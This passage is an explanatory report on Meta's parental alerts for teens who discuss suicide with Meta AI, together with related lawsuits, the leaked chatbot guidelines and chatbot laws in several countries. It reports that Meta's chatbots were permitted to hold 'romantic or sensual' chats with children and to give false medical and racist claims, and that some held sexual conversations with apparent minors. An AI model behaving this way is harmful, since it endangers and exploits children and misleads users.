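Responders' actions on arrival matter as much as their speed. The officers Srivastava interviewed had no training in counseling. One urged a man's parents not to scold him, told him stories about cricketers who had struggled early in their careers, and gently warned him about legal consequences. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist who has worked with Meta in India, calls such visits psychological first aid. He says they can stabilize a crisis, but only if the person can then get expert care. India has fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people.

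The evidence for care after a crisis is more encouraging than the police totals. Celedonia and colleagues cite research that linked Danish clinics for people at risk of suicide to long-term reductions of 29% in fatal suicidal acts and 18% in nonfatal ones. The clinics offer counseling, therapy and practical support, whereas a referral that ends when the officers leave provides no comparable care.

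A visit can also do harm. Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, describe a US case in which Facebook alerted the police about a woman who repeatedly denied that she intended to harm herself. An officer made her undergo a mental health check anyway. Her denial doesn't prove that Facebook was wrong, because people at risk often hide their intentions, but either way she could not refuse the check. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) lists other dangers, including needless confinement, violent encounters with police and an increased risk of suicide. Celedonia and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest in communities with a history of police brutality, so a Black teenager's parents may reasonably fear the visit as well as the crisis.

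Halsband and Heinrichs ask when people have a duty to rescue a stranger. In their first example, a woman finds a man about to jump from a bridge. She has to help because his life is in danger, nobody else is there, her help will probably work, and she would sacrifice little. They conclude that Facebook has no duty to scan everyone's posts, though it may play a part in suicide prevention if it follows rules that respect users' autonomy.

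The case for contacting emergency services is stronger for a chat with Meta AI than for a social media post. Friends can see a post and respond, whereas Meta may be the only one in a position to know what a teen has told its chatbot. But whether contacting emergency services is likely to help depends on who responds, and Meta has little control over that.

### When a parent doesn't read the alert

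Suppose that at 11:40 pm Callum clearly tells Meta AI that he is going to end his life that night. By 11:50 a reviewer has confirmed the danger and alerted his mother, but she is a nurse on a night shift and her phone is in a locker until seven. His father is asleep down the hall, but he gets no alert because only one parent can supervise an account.

| Option | What it could achieve | Cost |
|---|---|---|
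| Wait for his mother | Spares Callum a visit from strangers | He may be alone with the danger for seven hours |
| Send the alert again or phone her | Works if she only missed a notification | Uses up time, and fails while the phone is in the locker |
| Have Meta AI urge him to wake his father or call a helpline | Starts at once and leaves Callum in control | Depends on a boy in crisis following a chatbot's advice |
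| Contact a second adult | His father could be with him in a minute | Works only if the family named him beforehand, and Meta has announced no such option |
| Call emergency services | Brings help even if nobody in the family responds | Police or paramedics arrive at midnight, and he may end up in hospital against his will |

The second adult would be the best option. Engadget's *Meta will alert parents if their teens discuss self harm* describes a model for this, ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May. Without a second adult, Meta should call emergency services immediately and try Callum's mother at the same time. OpenAI has said it may involve the police if it can't reach a parent, but in Callum's case, trying a parent first could waste critical minutes.

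An immediate call is justified only because the teen's message was clear. If he had written that he wouldn't be around much longer, he might have meant that his family was moving to Bristol, and the same call could send police to his home. Meta's rule of alerting parents when in doubt is defensible when the result is a talk with his mother, but it would be a bad rule for emergency referrals. When a message is unclear, it would be better for Meta AI to ask a follow-up question.

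A call to emergency services might also not protect the girl whose stepfather supervises her account. He may answer the door, and unless Meta tells the officers what she wrote, they may leave her in his care.

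## Investigations and lawsuits over Meta's treatment of minors

Meta announced the chat alerts on 16 July 2026, nine days after it appealed a jury verdict over its treatment of young people. A judge was still deciding what Meta had to change after another such verdict. Najib and Dunn also noted increased scrutiny of Meta's AI products. The complaints about its chatbots were mostly separate from the older complaints about Instagram and Facebook. The chatbot complaints came largely from a 2025 leak and had led mainly to letters and inquiries. Those about Instagram and Facebook concerned features such as recommendations and endless feeds, and had already reached juries.

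### The leaked chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules covered both Meta AI and the AI characters. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News.

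The standards allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not descriptions of sexual actions to a child during roleplay. One permitted example described an eight-year-old as a "work of art" (The Decoder, 2025). Instagram's minimum age is 13, so the rules covered children too young to use the app. The standards also allowed false medical information, and *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) reported that they allowed racist claims about intelligence.

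Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages on children didn't comply with its broader policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots held explicitly sexual conversations with users who claimed to be minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

Meta then announced measures it called temporary. It would train its chatbots to avoid flirting with minors, and would keep minors away from chatbots that other users had designed for sexual roleplay. The measures also included the rule against discussing self-harm with teens, although the leaked passages that caused the outrage were about sex and race. The leak may not have been the only reason for that rule, since the Raine lawsuit and Common Sense Media's critical test of Meta AI appeared in the same month.

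### Inquiries into Meta's chatbots

In a letter to Meta published by his office, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "inexplicable" that the standards ever contained the passages and objected that Meta revised them only when Reuters made them public. Meta says it acted slightly earlier, when Reuters sent its questions, but that hardly weakens Markey's point that Meta's own staff hadn't corrected the passages.

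Also that August, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced his own investigation, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about sexualized chats with children. Texas opened an investigation the same month into whether Meta AI Studio, where users create AI characters, misled people by presenting chatbots as mental-health tools. It is unclear whether any of these inquiries is still active, or whether Meta gave the senators full answers.

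On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, then ordered seven companies, counting Instagram separately from Meta, to provide information about their chatbots. *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (Ortutay, 2025) lists the others as Alphabet, Snap, OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. The FTC wanted to know, among other things, how the companies evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions.

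Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, explained that such orders let the FTC conduct a broad study without pursuing a specific law enforcement action. Receiving one therefore isn't an accusation. It is unclear how far the study had progressed by late 2026. An earlier FTC study of social media and video streaming took nearly four years.

The clearest result for Meta's chatbots came from a state attorney general's lawsuit that was mainly about something else.

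### New Mexico's case and the $375 million verdict

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state alleged that Meta had called its platforms safe for children despite internal warnings. It also alleged that Meta's recommendations steered minors towards predatory adults and sexual material, that Meta lacked effective age checks, and that it designed its apps to be addictive. The state sued over Meta's own statements and designs because a federal law, Section 230, generally shields online services from liability for what their users post.

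In the first of the case's two phases, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury heard the claim that Meta had misled consumers. Meta's lawyers said the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, but acknowledged that some gets through (Tribune Chronicle, 2026).

The jury found against Meta. The judge had told jurors to count the under-18s in New Mexico who used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who wouldn't have used them if they had been. They counted 75,000 violations. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. The jurors applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each violation, for a total of $375 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that this was less than a fifth of what the state had sought.

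In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares). Meta argued that a court can make a polluting factory stop its emissions but can't shut the factory down. The judge accepted the comparison, treating Meta's platforms as the factory and harm to children as the pollution.

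On 6 August, three weeks after Meta launched the chat alerts, Judge Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a youth mental-health crisis in the state (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, bringing the total to $942 million.

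Judge Biedscheid relied partly on an estimate by Zachary Ward, a health science expert. Ward calculated that 22% of the state's middle and high school students with at least one risk factor for suicide would have had none without social media. Meta's experts replied that research hasn't established that social media causes mental-health harm, but the judge thought they had considered too little of the evidence. Ward's figure covers all social media and uses survey data from a single year, so it is weak evidence of how much Meta contributed. Biedscheid reduced the payment because other companies share the responsibility.

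Meta said it would appeal, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Most of the ordered changes last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

New Mexico also won a $25 billion penalty against Meta in October 2026. That case was unrelated to the child-safety verdict and concerned misleading statements about user data and other policies. Knauth and Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, quoted legal experts who think an appeal court may well reduce the penalty.

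### What the New Mexico ruling means for teen safety tools

Biedscheid wrote that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the case. He ordered the company to keep Teen Accounts in New Mexico and barred it from weakening the protections unless the state or the court agrees.

Some of his terms are stricter than Meta's rules. Outside New Mexico, 16- and 17-year-olds can loosen most settings themselves, but under the order they need a parent's consent unless they are legally independent. Parents currently give consent through supervision. If Meta keeps this process, the order could lead more families in the state to use supervision, and more parents could receive chat alerts.

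The order also limits under-18s to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. It bars most notifications at night and during school hours, and requires like counts to be hidden unless a parent agrees to show them.

Demonstrations in court showed that people had to go through several menus to find Meta's reports on harmful content. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that these reports measure how well Meta detects problems such as suicide content, not how common those problems are. A count of chat alerts would have the same weakness, because it would leave out every teen the classifier missed.

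Companies report suspected child sexual exploitation to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to the police. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit for internet crimes against children, testified at the trial that officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports because nobody at the company had looked at them first. He called most of Meta's reports "junk tips". The judge ordered Meta to have a person check reports of newly found abuse images before sending them.

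Those reports concern a different crime and a different system, but the lesson probably applies to suicide too. If Meta ever stops having people check chat alerts, or doesn't have them check emergency referrals, parents and police will have to sort out its mistakes.

In three paragraphs on chatbots, Biedscheid wrote that Meta had told the court at length how teens get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that users didn't use its chatbots as intended. He thought such misuse was to be expected. He ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor. These provisions don't cover conversations about suicide or require Meta to alert parents.

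### The Los Angeles trial

In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified as Kaley or by her initials, KGM, sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. She said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental-health problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Because of Section 230, her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

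Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that he still believed existing research hadn't proved that social media harms mental health (Ortutay, 2026, *As Meta battles addiction claims in court*). On 25 March, a day after the New Mexico verdict, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

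In early June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and repeated its view that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube said it would also appeal.

The verdict is weaker evidence about today's safety tools than the New Mexico ruling. Kaley turned 18 before Meta introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, so her case isn't evidence of whether they work. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and some will involve teens who had Teen Accounts. In late July, after the chat alerts began, the families of four teenagers who died by suicide sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

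### The August 2026 settlement

On 26 August, Meta (2026) announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general, covering 48 states (all but New Mexico and Florida), the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta put the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, but roughly $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making their own payments. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gave slightly lower figures for the payment and the number of states.

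The settlement needed court approval when Meta announced it. Teens would get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 am by default. Meta would also encourage parents to set up supervision and would notify them when a teen links a secondary account. This could narrow one of the gaps in the chat alerts, since a parent who learns of a second account can ask to supervise it. Parents would still not be notified of a second account that the teen never links.

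Meta's summary of its largest settlement over its treatment of minors lists no terms specifically about Meta AI. The settlement therefore doesn't seem to require the chat alerts or prevent Meta from changing them.

### Whether pressure produced the alerts

When Meta announced the search alerts in February, two critics objected to the timing. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation called them "yet another cynically timed announcement that passes the buck to parents", DESIblitz reported. Josh Golin of Fairplay said Instagram was "clearly making this move now" because it was on trial in two states. Meta also said that day that alerts about AI conversations would follow in the coming months. Neither critic was commenting on those alerts, which came in July.

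| Date | What Meta did for teens | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Promised parental controls for AI characters and insights into AI chats | The FTC's chatbot study had begun a month earlier |
| January 2026 | Paused teens' access to AI characters | The New Mexico trial was days away |
| 26 February | Announced search alerts and said chat alerts were in development | Trials were under way in New Mexico and Los Angeles |
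| 24 and 25 March | | Juries in both cases found against Meta |
| April | Launched topic insights | The second phase in New Mexico was due in May |
| May and June | Extended search alerts to more countries | The New Mexico judge heard the second phase; the Los Angeles judge upheld the verdict |
| 16 July | Launched chat alerts | Meta had just appealed in Los Angeles and was awaiting the New Mexico ruling |

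In its July announcement, Meta said the alerts came out of work with parents and outside experts. Larry Magid's statement that he advocated for the alerts supports part of this account, because it shows that at least one adviser wanted them for reasons unrelated to the trials. But Meta did not say when the work began, and that date would be the best test of its account.

Meta was already working on the chat alerts on 26 February, so the verdicts a month later can't have started the project, though they may have sped it up. The lawsuits, the leak and the FTC study all came earlier and could have influenced the project from the beginning.

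The timing is also weaker evidence than the critics suggest, because Meta was under legal pressure the whole time. Between 2 February and 16 July, at least one of the two cases was in trial on roughly 70 of 165 days, and the New Mexico case was unresolved throughout. Almost any launch for teens in those months would have looked like a response to a lawsuit. The same caution applies to Biedscheid's remark about improvements during the litigation, because it had lasted more than two and a half years.

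Competition may also have led Meta to add the alerts. OpenAI had been sending parents similar notices since September 2025, and Meta would have looked worse the longer it went without them. Common Sense Media had also asked Meta in August 2025 for human review and more parental oversight. Competition and pressure from Common Sense Media both fit the timing as well as the trials do.

Burrows's complaint was about the timing of the announcement, and it could be right even if everything Meta says about its experts is true. A company can plan a feature for a year and still choose an announcement date that helps its legal position. Internal messages about when the project began and who picked the launch date could show whether Meta did this. Plaintiffs have obtained many internal Meta documents about other features, so such messages may eventually become public.

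Two earlier episodes are better evidence that pressure changes Meta's behavior. Meta said it removed the passages from the leaked standards after Reuters asked about them. It also withdrew the AI characters from teens without waiting for the off switch it had promised parents. The American Bazaar (2026) noted that the withdrawal came days before the New Mexico trial and saw it as more of a strategic shift than a routine update. That reading is plausible, since the October plan gave no reason to act that month.

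Given that record, outside pressure probably helped make parental alerts a priority at Meta. There is much less reason to think that either trial determined the July launch. Parents also can't infer from Meta's motive whether the alerts work, because a feature built to impress a judge or out of concern for teens could either warn a parent in time or miss most teens at risk.

### Whether the alerts shift responsibility to parents

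Burrows's other criticism, that Meta shifts responsibility to parents, doesn't depend on timing. Golin argued that all children deserve protection whether or not their parents use supervision, and that a product that isn't safe without a parent's involvement shouldn't be marketed to teens. Fairplay made a similar complaint about topic insights in April, according to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*. Ged Flynn, chief executive of the British suicide-prevention charity Papyrus, said parents want Instagram to stop showing harmful content to their children, not to send a warning after a child has searched for it.

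Meta rejects these allegations. On its page about the lawsuits, it says it has listened to parents and made real changes, including Teen Accounts. In 2025, research by the Molly Rose Foundation found that Instagram was still recommending suicide and self-harm material to vulnerable young people. Meta said the research misrepresented its efforts.

The criticism fits the search alerts better than the chat alerts. Instagram already blocked the search terms, and the new feature only told parents when teens tried to search for them. In the July announcement, Meta also promised better replies from Meta AI, which would reach teens whose parents do nothing. But the alerts themselves protect only teens whose parents supervise them, and those teens are probably a minority.

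Biedscheid accepted that parents, teachers and teens all have a part in keeping children safe, but added that Meta's platforms "ultimately create the need for the protection". His order still relies heavily on parents, requiring their consent for looser settings and making Meta pay for a campaign to educate them. He refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms because the state's requests were vague and would probably have conflicted with Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. He also declined to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because that would have put Meta at a disadvantage against rivals that weren't part of the case.

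Those limits apply only to the judge, so Meta can still change what Instagram recommends to a distressed teen at any time, without asking the teen's parents to do anything.

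## What laws require of chatbots when a minor is at risk

Neither the New Mexico order nor the August settlement makes Meta tell a parent about a worrying chat, so any such duty would have to come from legislation. Lawmakers have passed many chatbot laws since 2025, and most of them deal with suicide in some way. A law of this kind can impose any of five duties:

- to avoid harmful replies, such as encouragement to self-harm
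- to direct the user to crisis help, such as a helpline
- to tell a parent
- to tell the emergency services
- to report to a regulator

A law that requires a "crisis protocol" is easy to confuse with one that requires alerts to parents. A company may be able to comply with a crisis protocol requirement by showing a teen a helpline number, without telling the parents.

It's also often unclear whether a law covers Meta AI. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws for companion chatbots, which people talk to for company, and Meta AI is a general assistant.

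### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol online.

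From July 2027, companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these referrals they made, and the office will post the data. If the law covers Meta AI, Meta will have to disclose how often the chatbot directs users to crisis help. The figure won't include alerts to parents, because the law doesn't require them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

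The law probably covers Meta AI. It applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Coverage therefore depends on what a chatbot can do, whatever the company built it for, and Meta AI keeps notes about users for later conversations. The law exempts bots used only for work such as customer service, video-game bots that can't discuss mental health, and some smart speakers. None of these exceptions fits a chatbot in Instagram's messages. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also warned in *California companion chatbot bill* that the law could cover chatbots not designed purely for social interaction. Meta could still argue that an assistant for homework and shopping doesn't meet social needs.

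### California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, eight weeks after Meta launched the chat alerts, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets a weaker requirement.

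When a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify the parent, if the parent's account is linked to the child's, or give the child a quick way to connect with a crisis helpline. A company that builds a helpline button can therefore comply without warning a parent. But once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot, the law requires it to notify a parent if practicable.

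An earlier draft was closer to what Lecher described. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, companies would have had to notify linked parents within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The harms included financial loss and discrimination, so parents might have received many notices. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as too prescriptive. The final version replaces the 12-hour deadline with "as soon as practicable."

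A company that chooses to notify a parent of an imminent threat must tell the child it is doing so. It can't use this option if the notice would risk serious harm to the child. That exception could protect the girl whose stepfather supervises her account, if she lived in California and the reviewer understood the danger. The later notice, after serious self-harm, has no such exception, but the law lets the company notify "a parent", which could mean her mother.

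These protections apply only to imminent threats. Callum's remark about not being around much longer probably wouldn't count as one, so Meta could alert a Californian parent about a similar remark without telling the teen at the time. But it would have to explain to all teens with linked accounts, in age-appropriate language, that it may alert a parent to signs of risk.

The law also covers record storage, about which Meta has said little. After notifying a parent of an imminent threat, a company must keep any record of a conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm for at least three years. This preserves evidence for a family that later sues, but it also means that the company keeps a record of a teen's conversations during a crisis.

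SB 1119 uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as SB 243, so it probably covers Meta AI too. If it does, parents could block Meta AI for under-16s from 1 July 2027, which they can't do now. Teens would be limited to an hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changed the settings. Large companies must have an independent audit by 2029 and publish a summary, which could reveal some of what Meta hasn't disclosed about its alerts. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue.

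Some of SB 243's protections for minors may lapse six months before their replacements take effect. SB 1119 repeals these protections, which include a reminder every three hours to take a break, but sets no date for the repeal. Under California's usual rule, the repeal would take effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to refer users to crisis help continues throughout.

The same day, Newsom signed another law that could reduce the number of teens the alerts reach. It requires social media companies either to stop offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll to under-16s or to keep under-16s off the platform, Lecher reported. If Meta excluded them from Instagram, its chat alerts in California would cover only 16- and 17-year-olds, as in Australia.

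### Other US states and Congress

*Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 15 by late August, including some whose laws cover only narrower subjects, such as mental-health chatbots.

Every companion chatbot law compared in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis help. Georgia's and Washington's laws also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, and Connecticut's and Rhode Island's also cover threats to other people. MultiState doesn't include telling parents among the common requirements it describes. Gluck and Fryc have a code for laws that require companies to report emergencies to law enforcement, but they don't apply it to any of the bills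 they list.

Most of these laws are less likely than California's to cover Meta AI. MultiState found that most of them exempt systems whose primary purpose isn't companionship, including virtual assistants. Several also apply only to chatbots that ask users unprompted personal or emotional questions. Meta presents Meta AI as an assistant, so the company could reasonably claim an exemption.

New York's law has required referrals to crisis services since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and let individuals sue, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington will also require companies to publish annual reports on the help they offer users in crisis, according to BakerHostetler's *Washington’s new AI companion chatbot law*.

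Congress had not passed a chatbot law by late August 2026. Gluck and Fryc listed three bills that had made progress. The KIDS Act, which would require a chatbot to remind all users every three hours that it isn't human, had passed the House. The CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act had passed committee.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced its proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. The bill did not pass that month, contrary to some accounts. Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the official record of the bill, showed no progress beyond its introduction when Meta launched the chat alerts. Members of Parliament debated the bill in October, and *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that committee hearings would start in the week of 16 November. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act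 is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year.

Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media* says companies would also have to disclose their thresholds for reporting a crisis. This is probably the source of the claim that C-34 requires "notification thresholds". Disclosing a threshold is a much smaller duty than notifying a parent, but it might still make Meta explain how certain its reviewers must be before they send an alert.

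Whether Bill C-34 would cover Meta AI depends partly on regulations the government hasn't written yet. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the bill's duties don't apply to private messaging, and teens on Instagram find Meta AI in their private messages. That exemption may not help Meta, because the bill has separate rules for chatbots. The blogger arcanistzed considers those rules less developed than the ones for social media in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. Osler also says the bill wouldn't require companies to search for harmful content, which leaves it unclear how they are supposed to notice a crisis.

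The bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s may affect the chat alerts more than any other part of the bill. According to MediaPolicy.ca, the ban would come first, and a new regulator could then exempt companies whose safety plans it approves. Canadian teens aged 13 to 15 could therefore lose their supervised Instagram accounts for months. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the committee to delay the ban until the regulator can review the plans.

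### The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search engines, pornography sites and services where users can come across each other's content. It clearly covers Instagram, but not every conversation with a chatbot. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, unless it searches the web or can produce pornography. Callum's private exchange with Meta AI may therefore fall outside the Act, though the Act does cover answers that people share in posts and might cover answers for which Meta AI searched the web.

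Since July 2025, services covered by the UK's Online Safety Act have had to protect children from content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Ofcom can fine services that fail to do so up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act doesn't require services to tell a parent or call an ambulance when a child seems to be at risk.

In February 2026, the government said it would extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Encouraging serious self-harm is a crime in the UK, so the change would limit what Meta AI could say to Callum, but it wouldn't require Meta to tell his mother what he had said.

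### Australia's eSafety codes and minimum age

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces two relevant sets of rules. Industry codes that took effect for chatbots in March 2026 require companies to keep companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors or giving them material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The requirements for a general assistant depend on the risk that it will produce such material. The codes don't require companies to warn parents about what a teen tells a chatbot.

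Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram and Facebook have also had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Courts can impose penalties of roughly A$50 million for breaking either set of rules.

Australia's minimum age for social media accounts makes the alerts less useful for younger teens. A 15-year-old in Melbourne can't have an Instagram account for a parent to supervise, but may still be able to talk to Meta AI on WhatsApp, where the minimum age doesn't apply and supervision isn't available.

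### Privacy law on reviewing chats and telling parents

Nothing in the privacy laws of the four launch countries clearly forbids the alerts, but some of those laws set conditions.

In the UK, a record that a teen may be suicidal is probably health data, which companies need a special legal reason to use. The Data Protection Act 2018 provides one for protecting under-18s from harm, which can apply without the child's consent if asking for it would undermine that protection. This gives Meta a plausible basis for letting a reviewer read Callum's chat. Under the UK's code of practice on children's data, services should also give children an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring them. A notification Callum saw weeks earlier may not be obvious enough.

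Callum also has the right to ask Meta for a copy of the personal data it holds about him, which should include any flag it has stored, even one the reviewer dismissed. At 15, he can probably do this without going through his mother.

Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life or health. The company must then notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay, so Meta would have to tell a Canadian teen about any alert it sent under this exception. Meta could instead rely on the teen's consent to supervision, but it is doubtful that this consent covers the chat alerts if the family set up supervision before they existed. Australian law has a similar exception for serious threats to life or health when it is unreasonable or impracticable to get consent.

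US federal law sets fewer limits. The main children's privacy law, COPPA, protects children under 13, who aren't allowed on Instagram. Another law lets companies give the authorities a user's communications in an emergency involving a danger of death, but doesn't require them to. Meta would probably rely on that law for emergency referrals in the United States.

### European rules and the global release

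Meta has promised to release the alerts worldwide, which is likely to be hardest in the European Union. EU data protection law, unlike the UK's, has no general exception for safeguarding children. It lets companies use health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person can't give consent. A teen calmly typing to a chatbot usually can, unless the law considers them too young. Explicit consent is therefore the safest legal basis, and the age at which children can give it for online services without a parent ranges from 13 to 16, depending on the country. Meta would also have to ask for consent from families that already use supervision.

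The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give minors a high level of privacy and safety, so regulators could object if an alert reveals too much or a chatbot does too little. The Act also requires platforms to tell the police about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life. Suicide isn't usually a crime in Europe, so this duty wouldn't normally apply to a teen at imminent risk. The EU's AI Act has no rule about warning parents, but it requires that people know they're talking to an AI system and bans systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm.

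### Laws compared by duty

| Law | In force | Duties when a minor is at risk | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | February 2024 | General duty to keep minors safe; reports to regulators; police reports only for suspected crimes | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | July 2025 for the children's duties | Limit harmful content, where the Act covers the chatbot | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
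| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Crisis help | $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Avoid harmful replies; crisis help; annual reports from July 2027 | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater |
| Australian industry codes | March 2026 for chatbots | Avoid harmful replies | About A$50 million |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Avoid harmful replies; crisis help; annual public reports | Damages in private lawsuits |
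| California SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 for most duties | Avoid harmful replies; crisis help; tell parents in some cases; audit summaries | $15,000 per child, plus damages |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Not yet law | Crisis protocols; disclosure of reporting thresholds | Multi-million-dollar fines |

### Whether any law required the alerts in July 2026

No law in force in the four launch countries on 16 July 2026 appears to have required Meta to alert parents. SB 243 came closest. When a user mentions suicide, it mainly requires the chatbot to refer them to a helpline, which Meta AI was already doing.

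Meta may have built the alerts partly because it expected a new law. Two weeks before the launch, a California Assembly committee considered the version of SB 1119 with the 12-hour notice to parents, and the state Senate had already passed the bill 39–0. But Meta was already working on the alerts in February, and there is no direct evidence that the bill influenced the company.

Because the alerts are voluntary, Meta can raise the threshold for sending them or withdraw the feature. Even in California after July 2027, it could stop warning parents about ambiguous chats.
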